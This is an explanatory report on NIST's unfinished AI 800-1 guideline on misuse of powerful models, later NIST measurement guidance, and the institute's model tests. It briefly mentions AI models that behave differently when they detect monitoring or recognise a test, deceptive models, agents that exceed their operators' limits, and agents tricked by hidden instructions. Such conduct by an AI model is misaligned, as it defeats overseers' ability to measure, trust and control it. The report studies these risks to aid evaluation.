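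The institute also began to lose staff. Elizabeth Kelly, its director, left in early February. Later that month, news organisations reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with weaker job protection. The plan threatened the institute, which was little more than a year old. NIST has not published the number of staff the institute lost.

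Comments closed on 15 March. Several organisations had sent detailed and mostly friendly suggestions, but neither a final version nor a third draft followed.

### "Safety" leaves the name

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that the institute's standards would no longer limit innovators. This is hard to defend as a description of the misuse guideline, which was voluntary and came from an institute with no power to regulate. Lutnick did not raise SIIA's stronger concern that legislators might one day make the practices compulsory.

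Lutnick's instructions changed the institute's work less than his language suggested. The institute would still help write guidelines, sign voluntary agreements with developers and test their models. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and he gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. He did not mention the draft guideline, but its two technical appendices cover the same subjects. He also added duties, such as assessing foreign AI systems for hidden flaws and opposing burdensome regulation of American technology abroad.

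The plan Trump had ordered in January came out on 23 July 2025 as *America's AI Action Plan*. The White House later summed up its purpose as finding and removing onerous regulations, but it also gave NIST and the institute several tasks. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. It was also to publish guidance to help federal agencies evaluate the AI systems they use, and to add AI to the standards that incident-response teams follow. The institute was to lead tests of the most advanced models for national security risks, working with their developers, and to study Chinese models for censorship and propaganda.

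The White House wanted the institute to measure chemical, biological and cyber risks, but did not ask for a general guide to how a company should manage those risks or decide whether to release a model. That difference probably mattered more to the draft, AI 800-1, than the removal of "safety" from the institute's name. The government can use tests to learn what a model can do without directing the company's choices, whereas the draft is mostly about those choices.

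By the following spring the guideline had no visible place among the institute's priorities. In a presentation dated 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the institute's five areas of focus:

- spreading the use of AI through the American economy;
- making other countries more receptive to American AI;
- tracking competition with China;
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI;
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

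The last two could include some of the draft's advice, particularly its advice on theft, but none of the five is about stopping a developer's own customers from using a model to hurt people.

#### Misuse returns as a security matter

Trump returned to misuse on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities and to set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order may not be read as creating a compulsory licence for new models.

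This arrangement partly resembles what GovAI's researchers asked for in 2024, since someone now sets a capability threshold in advance. But the threshold covers only cyber abilities, and the tests are secret. A developer may learn that its model exceeds the threshold without learning how to test the next one itself, which a public guideline could have helped with. NIST has only a small role, as one of the bodies that the responsible agencies must consult.

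### From artificial to super intelligence

The institute's third name followed from Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that agencies must use "super intelligence" (SI) in new reports, websites and letters. The order adopts the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law, which covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Trump also asked his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a new definition to Congress, so the term may come to mean something narrower.

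By the next afternoon, NIST had added the new term to *Super intelligence* (2017), its landing page for AI work for nine years. The institute was called CAISSI by 12 October, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials were about to leave for the White House.

According to Wiley, documents that agencies issued before the order stay as they are unless someone changes them. AI 800-1 therefore keeps its title and vocabulary, including "dual-use foundation model", a term defined in the now-revoked Executive Order 14110. A state or company that borrowed the definition would have to copy it out instead of citing the revoked order. Wiley also warns that federal language may diverge from the terms in state laws and international standards, most of which still refer to AI. In that respect, the old draft is now easier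 to use outside the federal government than NIST's newer documents.

### Still a second draft

According to NIST's own pages, the guideline is still a second public draft as of December 2026. NIST has not announced a final version, a withdrawal or a replacement.

There is little evidence of what happened to the draft after January 2025. NIST still describes the comment period as open on its notice of the second draft, more than a year and a half after it closed, so nobody seems to be maintaining that page. A NIST list of publications, updated on 2 March 2026, includes the guideline under "current drafts", but this doesn't show that anyone was working on it, because the list also includes the first draft, which the second replaced, and a 2021 draft on bias in AI that NIST finalized in 2022. NIST apparently adds drafts to the list and seldom removes them.

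#### The new numbers

A change in NIST's numbering has made it less clear what happened to the draft. On 9 November 2026 NIST released a draft of a new edition of its report on attacks against machine-learning systems, such as corrupting their training data. The previous edition was NIST AI 100-2, but the new one, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), is Special Publication (SP) 2400-102. The new edition has more on attacks against AI agents, and NIST is taking comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

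NIST has given the number 2400-801 to *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a draft from the institute that is open for comment until 22 February 2027. If 100-2 became 2400-102, one would expect 800-1 to have received that number.

The uplift document may have taken the guideline's place, and its number is some evidence for this. Earlier in 2026 the institute had used the numbers 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4 for other publications, so if it had continued that series under the new system, the uplift draft would have been 2400-805. Going back to 801 suggests that whoever assigned the number regarded 800-1 as vacant, or at least did not expect to need its equivalent soon.

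But one converted number is weak evidence for a rule. NIST may have restarted its numbering in the new series, making 801 simply the first number. It also had no reason to renumber a guideline it was not reissuing. The two documents differ greatly in scope. Measuring uplift was one of several kinds of test in the second draft's appendices, while the guideline as a whole covered work from forecasting a model's abilities to responding to incidents after release. No source establishes whether SP 2400-801 replaces AI 800-1. The new draft may make some of the old testing advice redundant, but most of the seven objectives would still have no successor.

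### What stayed available, and who has used it

Anyone can still download both drafts from NIST. The text is also still free of copyright in the United States because federal employees wrote it, so a company could turn it into an internal policy, or a state could copy it into a statute, without asking permission.

The clearest documented use of the draft is by NIST itself. In August 2025 it published a concept paper on "overlays", which are selections from its catalogue of security controls, adapted to a particular kind of system. These were to cover generative AI, predictive AI, and AI agents working alone or together. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST planned to build them from the catalogue and three other documents, including "Draft NIST AI 800-1". Two months after Lutnick renamed the institute and a few weeks after the Action Plan, NIST's security staff still regarded the document as a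 usable source, even in draft form.

This uptake is modest. Planning to draw on the draft is less than following it, and the overlays are about protecting AI systems from attackers, so they could include the draft's advice on theft and access but leave out everything about deciding whether a model is fit to release.

There is little public evidence of companies, states or foreign governments adopting the draft. Some developers' safety policies contain similar ideas, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities, but several of those policies are older than the first draft and may well have influenced NIST. The guideline's best route to legal force would have been a state law that gave companies credit for following it, as Ohio's did for the Cybersecurity Framework. Such a law is less likely now because a state would be relying on a text that NIST may never finish, and because Trump's order of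 December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy.

#### Newer documents on neighbouring subjects

NIST has since done related work on AI incidents. The Action Plan prompted it to hold a workshop in May 2026, which more than 400 people attended. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the resulting report covers harm from misuse as well as from malfunctions and attacks on AI systems. NIST's next steps include updating its general guide to cybersecurity incidents. They may also include writing something for the companies that develop models, which would overlap with Objective 6 of the draft, on responding to misuse after release.

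The institute then wrote a short guide with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for cyber defence. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) offers ten voluntary practices to companies that train or test highly capable agents. It covers the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and breaks through its operator's limits. If a criminal tricks the agent with a hidden instruction, the resulting actions count as instructed and fall outside the definition, so the guide covers almost exactly what the misuse guideline left out.

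Some of the advice from NIST, NSA and CISA resembles the draft's. Companies should give agents no more access than their task requires, watch for ways of copying a model's weights, and have red teams attack the controls before relying on them. The agencies also tell companies to prepare for near misses, which commenters on the first draft had requested without success. The Center for AI Policy had wanted a companion to AI 800-1 on loss of control, and the agencies' guidance more or less provides one, although AI 800-1 itself is still a draft.

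### Why NIST did not finish it

No public document records a decision to stop work on AI 800-1, so any explanation is an inference. Other guidance NIST was writing in the same period is a useful comparison.

| Document | Subject | First draft, or earlier edition | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 600-1 | Risks of generative AI | April 2024 | July 2024 |
| SP 800-218A | Secure software development for AI models | April 2024 | July 2024 |
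| AI 100-4 | Synthetic content, such as faked images | April 2024 | November 2024 |
| AI 100-2e2025 | Attacks on AI systems | January 2024 | March 2025 |
| AI 800-1 | Misuse of powerful models | July 2024 | None |

Bad timing explains much of what happened to the draft. Akin notes that NIST released the misuse guideline as a first draft on the same day that it finished three companion documents. Those had taken about three months from draft to final version, a pace that would have finished AI 800-1 in late October 2024, before the election. The guide to synthetic content took nearly seven months, which would have put the misuse guideline in late February 2025, a month after the change of administration. The institute instead chose a second round of comments. This was proper under NIST's procedure, given how much it had rewritten, and it improved the text in several ways. It also left the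 decision to finalize the document to an administration that had not asked for it.

#### The change of policy

The new administration's policy is the most likely reason nobody took that last step, since its plan gave the institute other jobs.

NIST finished the 2025 edition of its report on attacks against AI systems two months after the inauguration. That report was also voluntary guidance for developers, so blanket hostility to AI guidance does not explain the silence about AI 800-1. The report is mainly a catalogue of attacks and defences, which does not conflict with a policy of removing barriers. AI 800-1, however, advises companies to delay some releases and occasionally to halt development. An official who wanted to please the new leadership would have had good reason to set the draft aside, even without an order. This account fits the silence better than a formal decision does, because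 a formal decision would normally leave some trace, such as a notice of withdrawal.

#### Too few people

Losing staff must have made the choice easier. Somebody had to read the second round of comments and settle difficult points, including how to define a company's risk tolerance, and the institute had been short of money from the start. It has remained small. In November 2026 an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), called it "tiny" and said that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried the AP's account of staff being asked to report informally to a White House office.

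The institute kept producing other guidance in 2026, including the incident practices in October and the uplift draft, so it evidently had enough people to write something. A staff shortage meant it could not do everything, and it dropped the misuse guideline because of its priorities.

#### Industry's objections

There is little evidence that companies were to blame for what happened to the draft. SIIA made some of the strongest criticisms of the first draft on industry's behalf, but it did not ask NIST to abandon the project. The institute had already softened the passages that companies were most likely to resent, such as the advice on cancelling a release. In October 2024, more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had asked Congress to make the institute permanent by law.

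Companies may have said different things in private. An administration that wanted to remove burdens from industry might also have dropped the guideline without being asked. Either would be hard to detect from outside.

#### The pace of the technology

The draft's age cannot explain much of what happened in 2025, though the text has become dated, particularly on cyberattacks and agents. When comments closed in March of that year, the draft was two months old, and the institute could have published it with light revisions. NIST also has a good way of handling fast-moving subjects. It puts a year in the document's number and issues a new edition when the old one is out of date, as it has done with the report on attacks against AI systems.

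Each month of delay has made the guideline harder to finish and the current draft less useful to publish. A final version today would need new advice on agents, new cyber tests and probably new definitions to match the change in federal terminology. That much rewriting would require NIST to release a third draft for comment.

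## The 2026 guidance on benchmarks, statistics and monitoring

While AI 800-1 remained a draft, the institute published three more documents in the same series, all about measurement. AI 800-2, from January 2026, is a draft on running automated benchmarks. AI 800-3, from February, is a report on the statistics of benchmark results. AI 800-4, from March, is a report on monitoring AI systems already in use. In July another part of NIST began testing models itself, with data it keeps secret.

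The three documents address some of the institute's own open questions. On its research blog, Keller and colleagues grouped these into questions about whether a test is valid, how to interpret its result, and how to measure AI in real use. Several matter for misuse. For example, evaluators don't yet know how to separate a model's best or worst performance from its average, when they can rely on one model to grade another, or how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards. They also lack a good way to measure the effect of a safeguard, which was the hardest figure to justify in the earlier ransomware example, and none of the three documents provides one.

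### AI 800-2: from an aim to a reported result

In an automated benchmark evaluation, software or a second model grades the answers, so nobody has to mark each one by hand. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, test or use AI. NIST acknowledges that such tests cannot serve every purpose, but considers them especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. The draft has nine practices in three stages:

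1. *Prepare*: define the objective and select benchmarks that meet it.
2. *Run*: design the protocol, write the code, run the test while tracking the results, and fix the bugs.
3. *Report*: analyse the results statistically, share the details and data, and qualify the claims.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft and adds advice on the first two stages for outside evaluators. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States.

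The fictional company that worried about ransomware gangs can illustrate one practice from each stage. It now wants to know whether its model would help the gangs find flaws in the software that small businesses use.

Practice 1.1 is to define the objective. The International Network recommends starting with the reason for the test, because every later choice depends on it. The company wants to forecast misuse, so it needs the model's best performance with the safeguards switched off, not a typical customer's experience. It then chooses to measure how often the model can locate a security flaw in a short sample of business software. It also writes down what this leaves out, such as exploiting the flaw, choosing a victim and collecting the ransom, so that nobody later presents the score as proof that the model can or cannot carry out an attack.

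The company chooses 400 samples of realistic code in which its testers have planted flaws. Other developers have published scores on puzzles from hacking competitions, but the code samples are closer to what the company wants to measure. Because the testers know where each flaw is, software can check whether the model found it. The International Network warns, however, that automatic grading draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. In this test, software can't check whether a criminal would find a flaw worth using.

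Practice 2.1 is to design the protocol, the procedures for giving the model its tasks and scoring its answers. The institute names four aims for a protocol: comparable results, conditions close to real use, controlled costs, and good performance from the model. These aims can conflict. Giving every model the same prompt makes the results easier to compare, but a prompt that suits one model may make another look weaker than it is. The International Network handles this by keeping the grading identical and letting the prompts vary when the aim is to find out what each model can do.

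The company therefore has to tune its prompts, and it needs different samples for tuning and for the final test. The International Network calls using the same samples for both "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in such work. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using two to five samples for early exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final test. The company reads the model's answers on five samples, tunes its prompts on 295, and doesn't look at the other 100 until it has fixed every setting. It then runs the model five times on each of those 100.

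Before trusting the score, the company should also read some of the transcripts, because an average can hide several kinds of mistake. The model may have refused to answer, which looks like inability in the results, although an attacker might get around the refusal. It may have found the answers online or in a file the testers left behind. A cloud provider may have served a degraded version of the model. The model may also have recognised the test and behaved differently without saying so.

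Practice 3.3 is to report qualified claims. Suppose the model finds the planted flaw in half of its attempts. "Our model can find half of all software flaws" would be a bad summary. A better one is that the model, with tuned prompts and no safeguards, found the planted flaw in 50 percent of 500 attempts on 100 samples of business software, and that the company did not test whether the model could exploit the flaws. This summary is longer, but readers can tell from it what the company did.

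#### Comments on the draft

The most detailed published response is the *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. Between early 2024 and late 2025, newer models became steadily more accurate but only slightly more reliable. The researchers judge an agent's reliability by whether it behaves the same way each time, copes with small changes such as a reworded request, and can predict when it is likely to fail, and by how severe its failures are.

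The draft treats the number of runs per question as a setting to weigh against cost. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. An agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time may always fail on the same 30 percent of tasks, or it may fail unpredictably on any task. A business can work around the first problem by giving those tasks to people, but it cannot do this for the second, and a single run does not show which problem an agent has.

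The researchers call their findings preliminary and are recommending their own framework, but this argument is sound regardless of the framework's merits. It also applies to misuse, because a gang that can keep trying may need to succeed only once.

The researchers also found that mistakes in a benchmark's answer key distort some measures more than others. On a customer-service benchmark, agents looked overconfident because the key was wrong about tasks they had confidently solved. When the researchers used only tasks without known errors, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own success.

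Civil rights and civil society groups also welcomed the draft in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) and asked NIST to expand it.

AI 800-2 is also unfinished. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST has since published neither a revised draft nor a final version. Neither appeared in NIST's list of the institute's news in early December, and the International Network's July guide still cites the initial draft. Evaluators abroad have already built on that draft. In August NIST released another draft, AI 200-2, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own evaluations.

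### AI 800-3: two kinds of accuracy

The company's score of 50 percent needs an error bar, and the right size depends on what the score is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is how well it would do on the wider class of similar questions. Both are legitimate measures of different things, like the two figures for fat in peanut butter.

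Suppose that the model has a 90 percent chance of finding the flaw in each of 50 samples and a 10 percent chance in each of the other 50. Its average is 50 percent. If the company only wants to know about these 100 samples, the sole source of uncertainty is luck from one run to the next. A single attempt with probability $p$ of success has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 for both kinds of sample. Over 500 attempts, the standard error of the average is

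$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09}{500}} \approx 0.013$$

or about 1.3 percentage points.

If the company wants to know about business software in general, it also has to allow for luck in the choice of samples. Another 100 might have included 60 easy ones. The chances of success lie 40 points above or below the average, which gives a variance between samples of $0.4^2 = 0.16$. The standard error is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16 + 0.09/5}{100}} \approx 0.042$$

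or about 4.2 points. With 95 percent confidence, the model's accuracy is roughly 47 to 53 percent on these samples, but 42 to 58 percent on the wider class.

The same formulas show what the company would gain from a different test, if half the samples were always easy and half hard.

| Test | Attempts | Standard error for these samples | Standard error for the wider class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 samples, 1 run each | 100 | 3.0 points | 5.0 points |
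| 100 samples, 5 runs each | 500 | 1.3 points | 4.2 points |
| 100 samples, 20 runs each | 2,000 | 0.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 500 samples, 1 run each | 500 | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 20 samples, 5 runs each | 100 | 3.0 points | 9.4 points |

Extra runs on the same samples soon stop improving the estimate for the wider class. The company would learn far more from 500 samples with one run each than from 100 samples with five, though it would need 400 more samples written. The last row shows that a company with only 100 samples that kept 20 for the final test would have a standard error of more than nine points. It would still be right to keep tuning and test samples separate, because tuning on the test samples could bias the score, and error bars would not show that bias.

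Evaluators often divide the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. In the example this gives 4.2 points, which is correct for the wider class but about three times too large for the fixed questions. Treating all 500 attempts as independent would give 2.2 points, which is too small for the wider class and too large for the fixed questions.

The distinction also affects comparisons. Suppose a rival model scores 56 percent on the same samples, with a similar spread. Its six-point lead on those samples is about three times the standard error of the difference, so it is almost certainly better at them. How strongly the lead suggests that it is better at the wider class depends on whether both models tend to score low on the same samples. If they do, most of the variation from the choice of samples cancels out, and the lead is still convincing.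 If their low scores are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about six points, and the lead could easily be due to chance. According to NIST's announcement of the report, some pairs of real models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

#### A model of ability and difficulty

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues recommend considering a *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM), a technique that other fields use routinely and AI evaluators rarely do. In simple form it is

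$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{correct}) = \text{model ability} - \text{question difficulty}$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)$. The logit turns a probability into a number that can be any size, so that a very able model can approach 100 percent without exceeding it. When ability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance.

If the company's model has an ability of 0, the easy samples have a difficulty of about −2.2 and the hard ones 2.2. A better model with an ability of 1 would succeed on 96 percent of the easy samples and 23 percent of the hard ones, for an average of 60 percent. The same increase in ability adds six percentage points on the easy samples and 13 on the hard ones. This is one reason a benchmark full of easy questions is poor at separating strong models.

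The model is "mixed" because it treats question difficulties as random draws from a larger population, which lets evaluators generalize to questions outside the benchmark. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues applied it to 22 leading language models on three popular benchmarks. It gave nearly the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simpler methods, with narrower error bars.

It also showed that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, were especially hard for the models. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or the writers misjudged how hard their questions were.

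On another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83 percent on two tasks, reading simple tables and spotting invalid arguments. The models tended to get a given table question consistently right or consistently wrong, but they were more likely to get the same argument question right on one run and wrong on the next. A single average hides this difference, which is the one that worries the Princeton researchers.

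The narrower error bars depend on extra assumptions. The simple equation assumes that all models find the same questions hard, which would be wrong if one model were good at chemistry and another at physics. The usual version also assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve, whereas the company's samples fall into two clumps. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, but they can't use a statistical model to determine whether planted flaws resemble the ones that programmers make by accident. If they don't, the "wider class" includes only planted flaws, and the 4.2 points leave out the most important uncertainty.

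The scoring rule can matter even more than the error bar. If the company counts a sample as solved when any of the five attempts succeeds, the model's score rises from 50 percent to about 70. The higher score is more relevant to a gang that can check the model's suggestions and try again.

The institute has used a related method itself. CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 has an appendix on item response theory, the branch of statistics that the simple equation comes from.

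### AI 800-4: monitoring systems in use

Benchmarks run before a model's release cannot show how people will use it afterwards. In spring 2025 the institute held three online workshops on monitoring, one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 outside experts, and one for 157 members of NIST's AI consortium. It also reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts this material into six kinds of monitoring.

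| Kind of monitoring | Question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Gradual decline is hard to detect, and data with known right answers is scarce |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Developers know little about who uses it and why |
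| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Many organisations do not track violations of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Nobody can easily see what people do with open-weight models |

Several problems affected every kind of monitoring. Participants said they had no trusted standards for it and often did not know what to measure. They also said it was expensive and qualified staff were scarce. They worried about privacy, because even a log without names can identify someone through the times and details of their activity.

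Participants and papers described the sharing of incident information as especially weak. Companies have little incentive to report their own failures, and each public incident database has its own criteria for inclusion. Some participants did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. One complained that incident monitoring depends too much on news coverage. This would be a serious limitation for misuse, since criminals who get useful help from a chatbot have no reason to disclose it.

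Rao and colleagues catalogue problems but offer no methods for solving them. Objective 6 of AI 800-1 had already advised developers to monitor for misuse, and the workshops help explain why a willing company might struggle to do so. But misuse itself gets little attention. The only security-specific problem is about deceptive models, and the most direct example of misuse, people adapting open models to produce sexual images of children, appears under compliance.

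The evidence is better at showing which problems practitioners recognise than which matter most. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from staff notes. Two reviewers sorted the statements into categories, and the counts reflect what participants chose to talk about. About 84 of the 157 people at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers, so developers' difficulties may be underrepresented. Rao and colleagues note that human factors came up more in the workshops than in the papers, and rightly suggest only that this could mean researchers have neglected the subject.

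Four of the report's eight authors had left NIST by the time it came out. When the institute asked workshop participants about their roles, it took the list of roles from AI 800-1's supply chain section, so its staff were still using parts of the unfinished guideline.

### Tests on undisclosed data

According to NIST's account of its evaluation work, the agency has tested automated systems since the late 1960s, starting with fingerprint identification. On 27 July 2026, it announced its newest programme of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). The Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs it, separately from the institute.

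AITE addresses the overlap between training and test material, which neither careful prompts nor better statistics can remove. NIST keeps the test data private. An outside organisation can contribute a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, and learn how well leading models do. A developer can submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data. Taking part is voluntary.

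NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the first three tests, in which a model receives text and images and answers in text:

- *Quantum dots*: the model takes on a basic task in controlling tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons. The test has 641 trials, and NIST scores it by the average squared error.
- *Human genomes*: the model helps check apparent differences between a person's DNA and a reference genome. There are 10,000 trials, scored by the error rate.
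- *Public safety*: the model looks for emergencies in images. There are 3,000 trials, and the score weighs missed events against false alarms.

In its road map for the AITE programme, NIST (2026) said it was starting with three tests and results from a single model, and hoped eventually to have hundreds of tests. It plans to publish a leaderboard that gives the uncertainty of each score, which many public leaderboards leave out. NIST's *FAQs* caution that a model's results on these tasks may not carry over to others, which is sensible because three tasks are too few to represent any wider class.

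Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outsiders cannot check a hidden answer key for mistakes, so they have to trust NIST to find them. A developer could also gradually fit its models to the hidden data, without seeing it, by submitting many versions of a model and keeping the highest scorer. NIST could limit this by restricting submissions or replacing the data from time to time.

None of the first tests concerns misuse, though the arrangement would suit some misuse tests well. Commenters on AI 800-1 had disagreed about whether developers should publish their tests. If a neutral laboratory held the questions, several developers could use the same test without publishing it. But NIST protects AITE's data as sensitive but unclassified, so the most dangerous knowledge about weapons would have to be kept elsewhere.

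### Measuring a model and deciding about it

Only AI 800-1 has advice on whether to release a model.

| Document or programme | Status in December 2026 | How to measure | When to hold back a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Second draft | General advice, with more detail on chemical, biological and cyber risk | When the remaining risk is above the company's own tolerance |
| AI 800-2 | First draft | How to choose, run and report automated benchmarks | No advice |
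| AI 800-3 | Published | How to analyse the results | No advice |
| AI 800-4 | Published | A list of unsolved problems in monitoring | No advice |
| AITE | First phase | NIST runs the tests | No advice |

The newer documents are clearly better on measurement. AI 800-1 told developers to take uncertainty into account, while AI 800-3 shows them how to calculate part of it. They are also useful to many more people, because a hospital choosing a chatbot needs a valid test as much as a developer worried about hackers does. But even with good measurements, someone still has to decide what to do with the results. The Princeton researchers suggested moving AI evaluation closer to aviation, where an aircraft must meet reliability targets before it enters service. That would add thresholds to a document that so far has none.

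Suppose the fictional company had decided in advance to delay its release and add safeguards if the model could find more than 55 percent of flaws in business software. The model scored 50 percent. Generalized accuracy is the right measure here, because gangs will not limit themselves to the company's 100 samples, and its range of 42 to 58 percent includes the threshold. The range for benchmark accuracy, 47 to 53 percent, is below the threshold but applies only to those 100 samples. With about 275 samples and five runs of each, a score of 50 percent would put the whole range for generalized accuracy below 55 percent.

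AI 800-3 would thus keep the company from releasing the model on evidence that was weaker than it looked. It does not address whether 55 percent was a sensible threshold, or what the company should do while its testers write another 175 samples. For the second question, the company would need AI 800-1, which recommends a margin of safety when the evidence is uncertain and suggests delaying the release or limiting it to fewer people.

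## The institute's test reports on individual models

The institute has no power to make a company hand over a model for testing. It gets American companies' models through voluntary agreements, and it can download open-weight models like anyone else. The public learns much more about the downloaded models than about those provided under the agreements.

### Agreements and downloads

Under the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the institute was to receive major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every leading developer. On 5 May 2026, the institute widened its coverage by announcing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With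 Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that it had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

CAISI outlines the terms in its announcement. The institute can test models before and after release and do joint research with the developers. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities. The announcement does not specify how long the institute has to test a model, or whether a developer must wait for the results before releasing it.

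By that date the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but had published reports on only about five. Developers publish little about these tests either. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), its safety report on the model o1, mentions the institute's tests but says they are "not included in this report". OpenAI has since described some benefits of the collaboration, including joint red-teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse. The agreements may therefore improve safety without producing a public report, but outsiders can't tell how often they do.

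The separate arrangement under Executive Order 14409 is even more secretive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the classified standard for cyber abilities and decides which models meet it, so no outsider could catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments.

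The institute needs no agreement with the developer to test an open-weight model. It downloaded the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. This kept its private test questions from the Chinese companies, but the results may not match what customers of those companies' services get. The bigger drawback is that the institute can't test a model this way until everybody else can download it too.

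### A joint test of o1 in late 2024

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024. The institute and its British counterpart, then called the UK AI Safety Institute, had already tested a version of the model and given OpenAI their initial findings. They published their results on 18 December. The results are now of historical interest, since o1 is far weaker than current models, but the joint report is one of only two that the institute published on American models under the 2024 agreements.

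The two institutes tested o1's abilities in cyber, biology, and software and AI development. They compared it with its earlier preview, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the main scores from US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024).

| Test | Tester | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking puzzles | US | 45 percent | 35 percent |
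| Hacking tasks at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" | UK | 36 percent | 46 percent |
| Improving machine-learning models (100 percent is the best human improvement) | US | 48 percent | 49 percent |
| Software engineering | UK | 50 percent | 67 percent |
| General reasoning | UK | 57 percent | 58 percent |

In biology, the American testers used multiple-choice questions about practical research. o1 did about as well as the best comparison models. Without extra tools, it scored below human experts in every category except reading tables. Software for analysing DNA and protein sequences improved its scores, particularly on questions about sequences. The British institute did not publish its biology results.

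The 40 puzzles came from Cybench, a public benchmark built from four hacking competitions. The model worked on a virtual computer with standard security tools and made ten attempts at each puzzle, with up to 100 messages per attempt. For the 45 percent figure, a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, which suits the case of an attacker who can keep trying. Across all attempts, o1 succeeded 34.5 percent of the time and the best comparison model 29.8 percent.

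#### How much the o1 scores could show

In their full technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give standard errors of 8.0 points for o1's 45 percent and 7.6 for the best comparison model's 35. If the scores were independent, the ten-point lead would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{8.0^2 + 7.6^2} \approx 11 \text{ points}$$

and would mean very little. But both models tried the same puzzles, so much of this error cancels out. o1 solved 18 and the best comparison model 14. Since o1 also solved every puzzle that any of the others did, the two models differed on four puzzles, and o1 won all four. If they were equally good and each of these puzzles was a coin toss, o1 would win all four one time in 16. This is suggestive evidence that o1 was better, though not strong evidence. The institutes were suitably cautious, and claimed extra ability only in cryptography, where o1 solved three puzzles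 that no other model had.

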